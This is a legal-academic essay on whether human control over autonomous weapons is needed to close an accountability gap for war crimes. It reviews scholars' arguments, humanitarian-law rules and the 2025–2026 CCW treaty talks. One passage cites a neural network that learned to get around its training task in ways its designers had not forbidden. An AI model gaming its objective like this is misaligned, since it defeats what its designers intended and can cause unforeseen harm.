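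McDougall (2019), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability*, dismisses the appeal to a duty to prosecute as circular. The duty applies only once someone has committed a war crime, and no one has committed one if no one had the required fault. Rebecca Crootof similarly argues in *War Torts* that if a violation is a war crime only when someone acted wilfully, autonomous weapons cannot at present commit war crimes. On that view, the strike on the bus gives the state nothing to prosecute, so the state has not neglected its duty, just as a country that has promised to prosecute every murderer does not break its promise when someone dies in an accident.

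States have never had a duty to ensure that a court can punish someone whenever their forces unlawfully kill civilians, so a defender of the argument cannot save it by widening the premise to include one. A gunner who honestly mistakes a bus for a tank is not guilty of a war crime, and nobody thinks that his state has broken the Geneva Conventions by failing to jail him. McDougall observes that if states had to prohibit all conduct that might kill civilians without making anyone criminally responsible, they would have to ban human soldiers too.

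A narrower and more plausible premise is that states must not conduct attacks in a way that guarantees that nobody can be guilty. Suppose a defence minister chose a weapon because his lawyers had told him that no court could convict anyone for what it did. Most people would say that he was not honouring the Geneva Conventions in good faith. But using an autonomous weapon does not normally guarantee that nobody can be guilty. A commander who sets one to strike buses is guilty of attacking civilians, even if he can do nothing after the launch. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, maintains that in almost all cases some person is "ultimately and obviously responsible" for deploying the weapon and for what follows.

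To rule out the strike on the bus, the defender would have to say that when the weapon selects a target, there must be someone who could be guilty of a crime for attacking that target. That person would need to know about the target and be able to prevent the attack, so the defender would already be requiring human control, and the argument would be circular.

The duty to prosecute has some consequences for how a state equips its army. A state that abolished its military police and destroyed all records of its strikes would breach that duty even before anyone identified a suspect. By the same reasoning, a state may have to ensure that its autonomous weapons record what their sensors detected, how the software interpreted it, and who launched them and on what orders. These records would help investigators a great deal, but they would not enable anyone to call off an attack.

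### Heller and Bo on mistakes

McDougall uses a demanding case to test whether any gap exists. She imagines a weapon that has passed its legal review and extensive testing, and that nobody has programmed or used to break the law. Because of something it has learned, it behaves in a way nobody predicted and kills civilians before anyone has a realistic chance to stop it.

Some lawyers doubt that an army could lawfully use such a weapon. The American military lawyer Charles Dunlap, whom McDougall quotes, argues that deploying a weapon one expects to attack "unforeseeably" is itself a punishable breach of duty. Tim McFarland similarly argues that using the weapon is illegal if nobody can take sufficient precautions to ensure that it strikes only lawful targets, and that anyone who does take them exercises enough control to close the responsibility gap.

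McDougall is not persuaded, because no testing can be exhaustive and in her view humanitarian law does not demand perfection. She mentions a neural network that researchers at Stanford and Google were training to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back. The network learned to get around the task in ways its designers had not thought to forbid. A weapon might similarly exploit a small, unnoticed gap in its instructions. She seems right that a careful army could still kill civilians without anyone being guilty, and in the bus case an ordinary recognition error was enough for this to happen.

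Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, accepts that there will be such cases but denies that they count against autonomous weapons unless the resulting gap is larger than the one that armies already have with human soldiers. A soldier who attacks a Red Cross ambulance because he mistakes it for an enemy tank has committed no war crime. Neither has a drone operator who kills mourners at a funeral because he genuinely believes they are Taliban fighters, even if he was grossly negligent in believing it. Accidents also go unpunished, as when an unexpected wind carries bombs aimed at a military base into a residential area.

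Heller also thinks critics exaggerate the problem of "many hands", the difficulty of finding the responsible person among the dozens who build and use a weapon. The more people involved, he suggests, the better the chance that at least one of them had guilty knowledge. He imagines a weapon that confuses police uniforms with military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it didn't know about the problem, but the programmer who had tested the software did. Heller would convict the programmer of aiding and abetting.

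This example fails because an accomplice needs a principal who has committed a crime, and the officer is innocent. A prosecutor would have to charge the programmer as a principal. The ICC would require the programmer to have been nearly certain that the software would kill policemen, and knowing that it can confuse two uniforms falls far short of that.

Heller's main argument does not depend on the example. The argument most weakens the premise that states must ensure punishment. If a soldier's honest mistake does not put his state in breach of that duty, neither should a commander's honest mistake about a weapon.

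Heller's comparison depends on whether the gap is measured by number or by proportion. Suppose, with invented figures, that an army's gunners wrongly attack 100 civilian vehicles in a year, 90 of them by honest mistake and ten knowingly. Autonomous weapons then replace the gunners and wrongly attack 40 vehicles, and nobody involved has a guilty mind. The number of attacks that no court can punish falls from 90 to 40, but their share rises from 90% to 100%. Heller would presumably choose the weapons, since his aim is to reduce civilian casualties. The higher share also doesn't mean that more guilty people escape justice, because none of the weapons' users is guilty.

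Bo objected in her 2025 reply that one cannot cleanly compare human error with machine error. Armies mostly combine people with machines, so a bad strike tends to result from several linked errors. In the bus case, a contractor might have labelled some pictures of buses as armoured vehicles, the testers might have used too few buses to notice, and an intelligence officer might have reported that the road was closed to civilian traffic. It would be arbitrary to count the strike as either a human error or a machine error. She added that good statistics on how often soldiers misidentify targets are hard to find, so it is unclear what error rate a weapon would have to beat.

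Bo acknowledges that mistakes in war already go unpunished but does not accept that this is inevitable. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on strikes in which civilians die and yet "everyone involved can tell themselves they are not responsible". The analyst feels that his commander pushed him to estimate low casualties, and the commander says he relied on the estimate. Calling the result a mistake can hide failures throughout the process, and AI adds more layers where things can go wrong.

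When Bo wrote, no prosecutor had yet brought a case over a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system. She therefore looks to aviation, where people kept blaming pilots for accidents even as automatic systems took over more of the flying. She worries that courts will treat the operators of military AI the same way. She also expects that criminal law will come to focus on failures to supervise, and on whether the accused could foresee and understand the risk rather than whether he wanted the harm.

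Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replied that how well people and machines work together is an empirical question. If targeting software helps soldiers identify lawful targets more accurately, he sees no reason to say it hampers them, though he finds Israel's use of Lavender and the Gospel worrying. He wants people in the loop only when the weapon cannot be trusted. In his view, a state that wants to use a weapon must show that the weapon complies with humanitarian law at least as well as soldiers would in the same situation. His rejoinder covers five topics but not accountability, and it does not answer Bo's argument about shared errors.

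That argument is a good reason to reform criminal law but a poor reason to infer a duty of human control. If contractors, testers and intelligence officers cause the errors, giving the operator an abort button leaves most of the causes in place and makes the operator an obvious person for everyone else in the chain to blame.

### Other ways to close the gap

Even if the premises were all true, states could satisfy them without keeping control over autonomous weapons, most simply by not using them. According to the Future of Life Institute, a 2015 Human Rights Watch report concluded that the accountability problem could not plausibly be resolved and called for a complete ban on fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) argues that only a prohibition can guarantee human control over individual attacks. Under either a ban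 or a duty of control, the army could not have used the weapon over the road in the form it did, but a duty of control might allow it to use the same weapon with a camera, a data link and an attentive operator.

States could also change the criminal law to cover people who use or approve such weapons carelessly, and McDougall reviews several proposals for doing so. Neha Jain would punish a commander who authorises a weapon for an operation if he should have been aware of "a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and fell far short of reasonable care. Geoffrey Corn would hold the officials who procure and field a weapon responsible for foreseeable failures of the review process. Peter Margulies would extend command responsibility to cover machines and require commanders to monitor a weapon in real time, review its results often and limit how far and how long it operates.

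Hin-Yan Liu draws an analogy with child soldiers. As he describes it, international law absolves children of responsibility for the crimes they commit in war, but prohibits adults from bringing them into war. Liu would likewise punish anyone who brings a machine that cannot be responsible into a conflict. McDougall answers that international law has not settled whether child soldiers are criminally responsible, and that Liu's offence would in effect ban the weapons. She also objects that the offences proposed by Neha Jain and Corn would not cover cases where everyone has taken proper care and civilians still die.

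That remaining gap seems acceptable. If the official commissioned a thorough review and the commander chose an empty road on good information, neither of them deserves prison. If the reports showed that the weapon confused buses with tanks and the commander sent it over a bus route anyway, the offence Neha Jain proposes would probably apply to him. It would not require anyone to have had any control over the weapon once it was in the air. The third premise is therefore true only while the law keeps its present fault requirements, which states could change.

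Heller proposes replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". People would decide beforehand, away from the fighting, which class of targets is lawful and whether the weapon can find them at least as well as soldiers can. He argues that operators will make such decisions badly in real time. In a study he cites, naval officers assessed incoming aircraft in six 18-minute simulations. They gave more weight to evidence that supported their conclusions, and experienced officers were as biased as trainees.

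If the study is a fair guide to combat, an operator with full control would still often make honest mistakes, which go unpunished. The purpose of requiring control was to guarantee that a court can punish someone when civilians die, but control only makes it possible for someone to be guilty.

### The principle of legality

Judges could not introduce these reforms on their own. Under the principle of legality in Article 22 of the Rome Statute, a person is criminally responsible only if the conduct was already a crime within the court's jurisdiction when it took place. The article also forbids extending the definition of a crime by analogy and requires judges to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. They therefore cannot treat a careless launch as an intentional attack just to keep the deaths from going unpunished.

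The principle would also limit the effect of an implied duty of control in court. If judges decided that states must keep control over their weapons and that the army in the bus case had failed to do so, the state would be in breach, but that failure alone would not make any individual guilty of a war crime. Similarly, neglecting the duty to verify targets is unlawful but is not itself a crime under the Statute. Article 22 leaves room for crimes that exist elsewhere in international law, but no treaty or settled custom makes it a crime to lack control over a weapon.

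The history of the Statute suggests that such a crime would first require a clear prohibition in existing law. Article 8 covers the use of weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or are inherently indiscriminate, but only if they are comprehensively prohibited and listed in an annex, which states have never adopted. McDougall, who represented Australia in negotiations on amending the Statute, reports that most states wanted a clear existing prohibition before they would agree to a new weapons crime. The crimes they added in 2010 and 2017, such as using blinding lasers, met that condition. A proposal on anti-personnel landmines had not succeeded when she wrote in 2019.

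She concludes that lawyers who want to restrict autonomous weapons because of a gap in criminal law have the order wrong. States should first decide whether to prohibit the conduct, and only then whether to make it a crime. This is a convincing account of how international criminal law has developed, though states can do both in one treaty.

### Does the duty already exist?

People who accept the argument draw different conclusions from it. Some think states already have a duty of human control, some think control is only a condition for convicting someone of a war crime, and others think states should adopt a duty of control by treaty.

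The best case for an existing duty combines the obligation to prosecute with good faith. States promised effective punishment for grave breaches, so they should not adopt weapons that leave courts with nobody to punish. Thompson Chengeta, whom McDougall quotes, calls accountability "the crux of International Law". Supporters can also cite statements by governments. In 2018 the CCW's group of experts agreed that people must remain accountable for decisions on the use of force, and that weapons should operate within a responsible chain of human command and control. Boulanin (2023), in *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability*, notes that states have recognised human responsibility as a principle, although they still disagree about further regulation.

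These statements are weaker evidence than they appear. The experts wrote that accountability must be ensured "in accordance with applicable international law", so the text refers to existing rules without saying that they require control over each attack. The text is also not a treaty. Even Human Rights Watch wrote in 2016 that international law offers "models for making control a legal requirement", which suggests that it did not think the law required control yet.

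McFarland's argument about precautions is a better basis for finding a duty of human control in existing law. If a commander needs some control over a weapon to take the precautions that humanitarian law requires, he must have that control or not use the weapon. But this duty comes from the rules on attacks, and he would have it even if no court had ever tried anyone for a war crime. It would also require only as much control as the precautions do. For a strike on a lone warship in an empty sea, the commander may be able to take all the necessary precautions before launch.

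### Control as a condition of liability

Existing criminal law better supports the modest conclusion that control is a condition of liability. An operator is guilty of failing to stop an attack only if he could have stopped it, and Bo's work on omissions depends on that rule. The rule does not imply that anyone had a duty to ensure that he could.

Driving illustrates the difference between making control a condition of guilt and imposing a duty to maintain it. A driver who kills a pedestrian during a seizure he could not have foreseen is not guilty of homicide, because he had no control over the car. But the law of homicide does not require every car to have a driver in control. That duty comes from traffic law, and the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic expressly requires every driver to be able to control his vehicle at all times. No treaty expressly imposes an equivalent duty for autonomous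 weapons.

### The incentive to have less control

If control is only a condition of liability, a user with less control may face less liability, like the operator whose console has no abort button. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a related problem for commanders, who can disclaim knowledge of what the system did because time passes between authorising an attack and the attack itself ("temporal displacement"). *Warfare* (2026) mentions the concern that a gap in accountability could encourage lawlessness, and adds that the person who decided to use the weapon may be a better candidate for blame than the weapon is.

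Dunlap would deny that there is any such incentive, since he thinks deploying a weapon that one expects to behave unpredictably is a punishable breach. He may well be right that a court martial could convict the commander of neglecting his duty. But deploying the weapon is probably not a war crime, because neither Additional Protocol I nor the Rome Statute makes every indiscriminate attack a crime. An offence of recklessly using a weapon that nobody can control would change that.

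| What happened | Present law of war crimes | With an offence of reckless use |
|---|---|---|
| The operator has an abort button, sees the bus and lets the attack run | He is probably guilty under the Protocol; the ICC is less certain | The same |
| The operator has an abort button but honestly takes the bus for a tank | Nobody is guilty | Nobody is guilty |
| Nobody can intervene, and the commander knows that the weapon often confuses buses with tanks | The commander is guilty if the court accepts recklessness; at the ICC he must have been nearly certain | The commander is guilty |
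| Nobody can intervene, and thorough tests gave no warning | Nobody is guilty | Nobody is guilty |

Such an offence would stop a commander from protecting himself by choosing a weapon that he cannot recall. It would need careful drafting, because an artillery crew cannot recall a shell either. The weapon over the road is more dangerous because the commander could not tell which vehicle it would attack. The offence should therefore depend on whether the user could foresee and limit what the weapon would strike, and not simply on whether he could recall it.

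It is hard to say how much the incentive matters in practice. Armies have military reasons to want control, since a weapon that attacks buses wastes ammunition and may also attack their own troops. Prosecutions for unlawful attacks are also so rare that few procurement officers are likely to consider them when designing a weapon. An operator who expects to be blamed for a machine's errors has a stronger personal reason to avoid supervising it. An army might also assign an operator who has no time to intervene, just so that there is someone to blame. A rule that merely required a human in the loop would make this easier.

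### Bo's proposal for a treaty

In her 2020 post, Bo argues for a new duty. She writes that states "should" adopt a treaty obligation to ensure meaningful human control, and she describes responsibility for omissions and the creation of supervisory positions as policy choices. She agrees with Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, who call meaningful human control a "responsibility attractor", meaning it draws responsibility to particular people.

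The obligation would give particular individuals a legal duty to supervise a weapon and suspend unlawful attacks, and it would require states to put them in a position to do so. An operator who had this duty but only three seconds to act would not be guilty, but his state would have failed to give him the means the treaty required. Bo's proposal therefore addresses the incentive problem at the state level, because an army could no longer lawfully avoid liability by leaving out the abort button. It would also make it harder to scapegoat an operator, since Bo would allow a conviction only if he clearly had a duty and could affect what the weapon did.

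Much would depend on who has the duty. The Raoul Wallenberg Institute's *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality* raises the question of whether "human control" refers to commanders, operators, programmers, designers or manufacturers. Bo wants states to identify everyone who bears a duty, taking into account how the army divides its decisions, what the weapon can do and the stage of its use, and then to write these duties into military law and rules of engagement. In the bus case, a commander might have to confirm before launch that the road was clear of civilian traffic, and an operator might have to look at each vehicle before the weapon attacked it. If the operator saw the bus and did nothing, a court would no longer have to search manuals and general rules for his duty to act.

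McDougall, writing a year earlier, opposed using the accountability gap to decide whether to restrict autonomous weapons. In her view, states have to decide whether they can tolerate the risk that a carefully tested weapon will still kill civilians unlawfully, and criminal lawyers are no better placed than others to answer that question. She also fears that people already expect too much of international criminal law. But states often impose duties partly to make enforcement possible. They require number plates so that the police can identify a driver who runs someone over, even though the plates don't make cars safer. Making it possible to hold people responsible is likewise a legitimate reason to adopt a duty of control, even if states will also want to know whether control would save lives. States would have to create that duty, as legislators did for number plates, because the law of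 war crimes no more implies it than the law of homicide implies a duty to display plates.

Even if a treaty imposed a duty of human control, an operator who breached it might still escape conviction at the ICC, because the Rome Statute has no general rule on omissions. States could add such a rule to the Statute's general principles, but the amendment would take effect only after seven-eighths of the member states had ratified it. They could instead add a new war crime to Article 8, which would take effect sooner but only for the states that accepted it. McDougall doubts that a treaty requiring meaningful human control would be any easier to agree than new criminal provisions. In either case, the principle of legality would prevent the ICC from applying the new rules to the commander who launched the weapon at the road before they took effect.

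## Duties of control in humanitarian law and treaty talks

Humanitarian law is a more promising source of a duty of control than the law of war crimes, because it binds an army before an attack, whether or not a court could convict anyone afterwards. But a rule can protect civilians without requiring a person to control the weapon. If the weapon over the road had hit a tank instead of a bus, with no human in control, the army would have complied with a rule that requires only a lawful result but broken one that requires human control.

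### Limiting a weapon's effects

Article 51 of Additional Protocol I bans attacks with weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the ICRC's delegate drew on rules of this kind during the last round of expert talks in Geneva. The delegate said that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Users must therefore be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. The ICRC regards this as existing law.

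The CCW already has rules that limit a weapon's effects without requiring anyone to control the weapon itself. Under its 1996 rules on landmines, armies may scatter anti-personnel mines from aircraft or artillery only if at least 90% of the mines destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup mechanism must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. Nobody watches these mines or chooses their victims. The commander in the bus case could likewise have limited his weapon's effects, even with no operator at the console, by confining it to a closed military road and setting it to shut down after ten minutes.

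Article 51 does not specify who must do the limiting. Israel's delegate wanted the Geneva text to focus on the legal outcome rather than how an army reaches it, and objected to any suggestion that a person must assess each use. On that view, very accurate software might be all the limitation the law needs. The ICRC insists that people set the limits. Article 51 alone is compatible with both positions, and the ICRC's is stronger only when the article is read with Article 57, which imposes duties on people.

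### What precautions require after launch

Article 57 requires people to judge the target and the likely harm before they attack. A commander who launches a weapon without verifying anything therefore breaches the article, even if the weapon then finds a lawful target such as a tank. It is less clear whether people must also be able to act on a new judgment once the weapon is in the air.

Diplomats argued over this point in September 2026. The chair of the talks, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had proposed that people could exercise control "directly or indirectly, provided they determine" from the anticipated effects that the attack would comply with the law. Pakistan's delegate warned that this determination could substitute for control. A commander might assess the attack in good faith and so satisfy the proposed wording, even if he could not restrain the weapon afterwards.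 The delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act.

Ireland wanted people to remain able to put their judgment into effect throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore thought this unworkable because an air-defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. Norway's delegate answered that the Irish wording did not require constant control. If the law requires someone to make a judgment at a particular moment, that person must be able to apply it to the weapon then. The delegate said that an assessment before activation is sometimes enough, but that the duty of constant care can require a new one when circumstances change.

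Norway's reading fits Article 57 well, though the article requires most precautions only when they are feasible. Suppose the road had been closed to civilian traffic and the police reopened it half an hour after the launch. The commander learns of this and wants to recall the weapon, but it has no data link. If no recallable weapon was available and he had good reason to expect the closure to last, he probably complied with the law. If a version with a data link was readily available, he should have chosen it, because Article 57 covers the choice of weapon.

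The duty to take precautions requires human control only where control would protect civilians. Suppose, hypothetically, that operators using a grainy video link mistake three buses in a thousand for tanks, while the weapon on its own mistakes one. If the operators' decision replaces the weapon's, the duty favours leaving them out. Some scholars even argue that humanitarian law could require armies to use autonomous weapons if they spare more civilians.

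### Weapons review and the duty to ensure respect

In a weapons review under Article 36 of the Protocol, the reviewer has to know what the weapon will do, so a state cannot properly approve a system whose behaviour it cannot predict. The reviewer might also conclude that some uses require human control, for example that an army may use the tank-hunting weapon near civilian traffic only if an operator confirms each target. But if tests show that the weapon can comply with the law without an operator, Article 36 gives the reviewer no reason to require one.

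Predictability has been contentious in the talks. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* criticised the deletion of a passage requiring a weapon's effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for its use. The experts also failed to settle when a modified weapon needs a new review. France and the United States said this work was unfinished at a preparatory meeting in September, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

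Under the first article of all four Geneva Conventions, states undertake to "ensure respect" for the Conventions. A state does this with soldiers by training them, giving them lawful orders and stopping violations. Since a state can't give orders to a weapon in the same sense, it must rely on the weapon's design and testing, and on the people who use it. Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that human control is an important means of ensuring compliance, but that each state should decide what form that control takes. That is a fairly accurate account of this particular duty, which requires diligence and leaves the method to the state.

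The ICRC thinks states must also do what they reasonably can to make others respect the Conventions, a reading that the United States rejects. This duty would matter most for arms sales. A draft from the expert talks, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), would have barred states from transferring autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully, with limited exceptions for training and countermeasures. A seller would then have to consider how the weapon performs and where the buyer means to use it. It would have to consider the buyer's operators only if the weapon could not comply with the law without them.

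### The freedom to hold fire

All these arguments weaken as machines get better at following the rules. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) therefore assume that autonomous weapons obey humanitarian law at least as well as soldiers do, and defend human control anyway. They define control as an operator's ability to intervene in the targeting decision while the weapon is engaging a target, so setting the weapon's limits before launch is not enough.

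Shany and Shereshevsky's main example comes from George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along the parapet, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but didn't, partly because of the trousers. The philosopher Michael Walzer collected several such stories. Shany and Shereshevsky conclude from these stories that the law of war permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but never obliges them to. An autonomous weapon would attack every legitimate target it found.

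Shany and Shereshevsky argue that a soldier's choice whether to fire matters in itself, even when the soldier acts out of anger or cruelty. As long as a person can still decide not to fire, neither the attacker nor the target has to regard the death as settled in advance, and Shany and Shereshevsky consider this openness part of human dignity. Their argument builds on the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, who holds that a machine lacks the ability to do otherwise.

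Suppose the commander's weapon detects a real tank whose crew are sitting on the hull, eating lunch. They have not surrendered, so the law allows the attack. An operator with a camera might let them finish, but the weapon will attack without waiting. Most people would feel that losing this chance of restraint matters, even though the attack breaks no rules.

It is harder to derive a legal duty from this feeling. The law leaves armies free not to attack, but a commander already uses that freedom when he decides whether to launch. The permission does not show that someone must be able to decide again at each target. An artillery crew firing at map coordinates never sees the men having lunch, and nobody thinks the law requires them to. If Shany and Shereshevsky are right about dignity, the same objection applies to much long-range warfare.

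They concede that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh the value of choice. They also concede that their argument would lose some of its force if engineers built weapons that showed restraint as people do, though they doubt that states plan to build such weapons. The first concession matters more, because supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons disagree about whether the weapons would reduce suffering.

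Shany and Shereshevsky also acknowledge that explicit rules requiring human control are hard to find in humanitarian law. They look to the Martens clause, a provision over a century old that refers to "the laws of humanity, and the dictates of the public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. In the precedent they cite, the ICRC used the principles of humanity and military necessity to argue in 2009 that attackers must use the least harmful means even against legitimate targets, but important states and commentators largely rejected this. Shany and Shereshevsky think their own starting point is safer because nobody disputes that the law permits force but does not require it.

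Duties of human control find more support in human rights law, which protects life and dignity, than in humanitarian law. Humanitarian law usually takes precedence in war because it is more specialised. Shany and Shereshevsky suggest giving human rights law precedence on concerns that nobody anticipated when states wrote the humanitarian treaties. This suggestion would meet resistance, since Israel asked in Geneva for a text confined to humanitarian law, partly to keep out obligations from other fields.

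### Making the state answer

If human control is meant to ensure that someone is held responsible for deaths, holding the state responsible is another way to do that. A state is responsible for what its soldiers do, so if Gaeta is right that the attack is the user's act, it is also the state's act. Nobody then has to decide whether the weapon is itself an agent of the state, and the state cannot avoid responsibility by arguing that the weapon malfunctioned.

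SIPRI's 2022 report applies state responsibility to conduct before an attack as well as to the attack itself. A state can breach its obligations by failing to review a weapon or to ensure respect for the law, even if no one had criminal intent. The family of a passenger hit in a strike could therefore cite a missing test as well as the strike. After an unlawful strike, the state must also stop any continuing violation and, where circumstances require, give assurances that it won't happen again. An army that kept sending the same weapon over the same road could hardly give that assurance in good faith. It might have to add an operator, but it could instead improve the software or withdraw the weapon.

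Enforcement is difficult. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. In 2012 it held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting Italian courts hear claims over Nazi war crimes, so victims usually cannot sue a foreign state in their own country's courts for what its army did. The passengers' families would depend on their own government to press their claim, which may have other priorities at the end of a war.

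Rebecca Crootof proposes building on state responsibility with "war torts", her term for serious violations of humanitarian law that make the state responsible even if no individual acted wilfully. A tort is a civil wrong for which a court orders compensation. Crootof compares autonomous weapons to the machinery of the Industrial Revolution, whose accidents helped to produce modern tort law. She favours strict liability, under which the state would pay compensation without anyone having to prove that the commander or the engineers were careless.

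Requiring the state to pay compensation fits the bus case better than bringing criminal charges against people who meant no harm. It also gives the state a financial reason to prevent the next strike by whatever method works best, whether or not that is human control. But a rich army might treat compensation as a cost of the campaign, and the proposal needs a court or claims commission that does not yet exist. Compensation can supplement a duty of control, but it does not give anyone the chance to call off an attack.

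### From guiding principles to "control and human judgment"

In 2019 the parties to the CCW adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles by consensus. The principles include the experts' 2018 wording on human accountability. Another principle leaves open what form human-machine interaction should take and when it should occur, as long as it ensures compliance with the law. Shany and Shereshevsky see a vague allusion to meaningful human control in the principles.

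Experts then worked to turn these principles into elements of a possible treaty through successive versions of a "rolling text". The November 2024 version contained a ban on using weapons that operate "without context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By December 2025 the text still required such control, but Human Rights Watch complained that it no longer made clear that a weapon without it would be illegal.

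The chair had also moved the requirement from a part of the text about existing humanitarian law to one about obligations specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. This suggests that the chair did not expect states to agree that they were already bound by the requirement.

In the final week the phrase "human judgment and control" became "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because the old order could suggest that a person must supervise the weapon continuously. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" in front of it might include a machine controlling itself. Britain deliberately read "control" more broadly, saying that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that may be necessary. Norway's delegate called the reversal a major concession.

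Delegates also disagreed about the measures for exercising control, such as limits on the types of targets, the duration and the area. The ICRC considered all of them a minimum for every autonomous weapon. Israel and Canada regarded them as tools a state could choose from according to the circumstances. Norway and Nigeria wanted to restore a limit on the number of attacks a weapon could carry out by itself. That limit would have made little difference in the bus case, since the first attack hit the bus.

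The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats pushed through extensive deletions on the last day. These removed a requirement that people review targets selected by AI, as relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Under that requirement, an operator would have reviewed the bus as a target before the commander's weapon could strike it. Austria later told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations, which it did not name, had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

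The report that the experts adopted on 4 September calls for "control and human judgment" to uphold compliance with the law. Italy's delegate summarised it as recognising that people exercise control directly or indirectly. The report also contains measures on responsibility and accountability. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) noted that an earlier draft of that part had ruled out transferring responsibility to machines and mentioned a "chain of human command and control". The campaign argued that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. Panama likewise said in September that control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible if a weapon does something that would amount to a war crime. France's delegate acknowledged after the adoption that states still had to work out how to implement accountability.

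### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with this text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. JURIST reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Since the CCW works by consensus, either country could block a treaty.

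*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank during the week. Løvold supports a treaty, and some of the account rests on what delegates said in the corridors, but the changes in wording are clear enough.

| When | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or only "consider and formulate", a protocol or some other "instrument or instruments" |
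| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force undecided |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold reports that Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. The experts will now draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it binds them. The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, defended the outcome as a significant step forward. According to JURIST, the ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate for a treaty. Both reactions are understandable, because the mandate commits states to produce a text, which the CCW had not managed in more than ten years of discussion,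 but a single state can still prevent that text from becoming law.

### Washington and Beijing

The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires weapons to allow appropriate levels of human judgment. In Geneva, the United States praised the experts' paragraphs on control and human judgment as a critical advance, but then opposed making such rules binding. It asked for a mandate of several years, with voluntary exchanges about how each state applies the law.

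In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, and the government had not published a new version by late September, according to 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Several of the directive's provisions resemble the safeguards that American diplomats helped to remove from the Geneva text. A state might want such rules as its own policy but not as an obligation to other states, because it can revise a directive whenever it likes.

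US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, November 2026). The written statements released after the talks did not mention this agreement. The Chinese account called more generally for keeping AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026).

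An unwritten understanding between two leaders can matter politically, especially when their armies are the most likely to use such weapons against each other, but it is weak as law. "Involved" could describe the commander who sent the weapon over the road, and neither government has explained what else involvement would require. China's diplomatic record is no clearer. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* finds that China's approach keeps a rhetorical commitment to human control but leaves ample room for interpretation.

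### Is there a customary duty?

A rule becomes customary law through a general practice that states follow because they believe the law requires it. A navy might keep a sailor beside its missile-defence gun only because it fears shooting down its own aircraft, in which case the practice is not evidence of a customary rule.

The best evidence for a customary duty is that states endorsed human control by consensus in 2019 and again in September 2026. Even Russia describes it as important for compliance. But several governments said they were not accepting a new obligation. Türkiye said, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, that the references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law. It added that accepting the word "must" did not mean it acknowledged settled rules of custom. Israel similarly described control and judgment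 as possible means of complying with the law, not as a separate rule.

The campaign for a treaty is more ambiguous evidence. The 98 states open to a new instrument may think the law does not yet require human control. But treaties can also write down rules that already bind every state, and the November drafts mentioned both codifying existing law and developing new rules. Anyone arguing that customary law already requires human control would have to show which of the two a state had in mind when it called for such control.

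State practice outside the treaty talks does little to show whether a customary rule requires human control. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that more than 60 countries signed a non-binding declaration on military AI in 2024, but only 35 of the 85 at the following summit signed its successor. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed report that drones tested by Ukrainian forces near Chasiv Yar in 2024 killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. One such test would count against a customary rule if other governments learned of it and treated it as normal, but it would not disprove the rule by itself, since states also break rules that everyone accepts.

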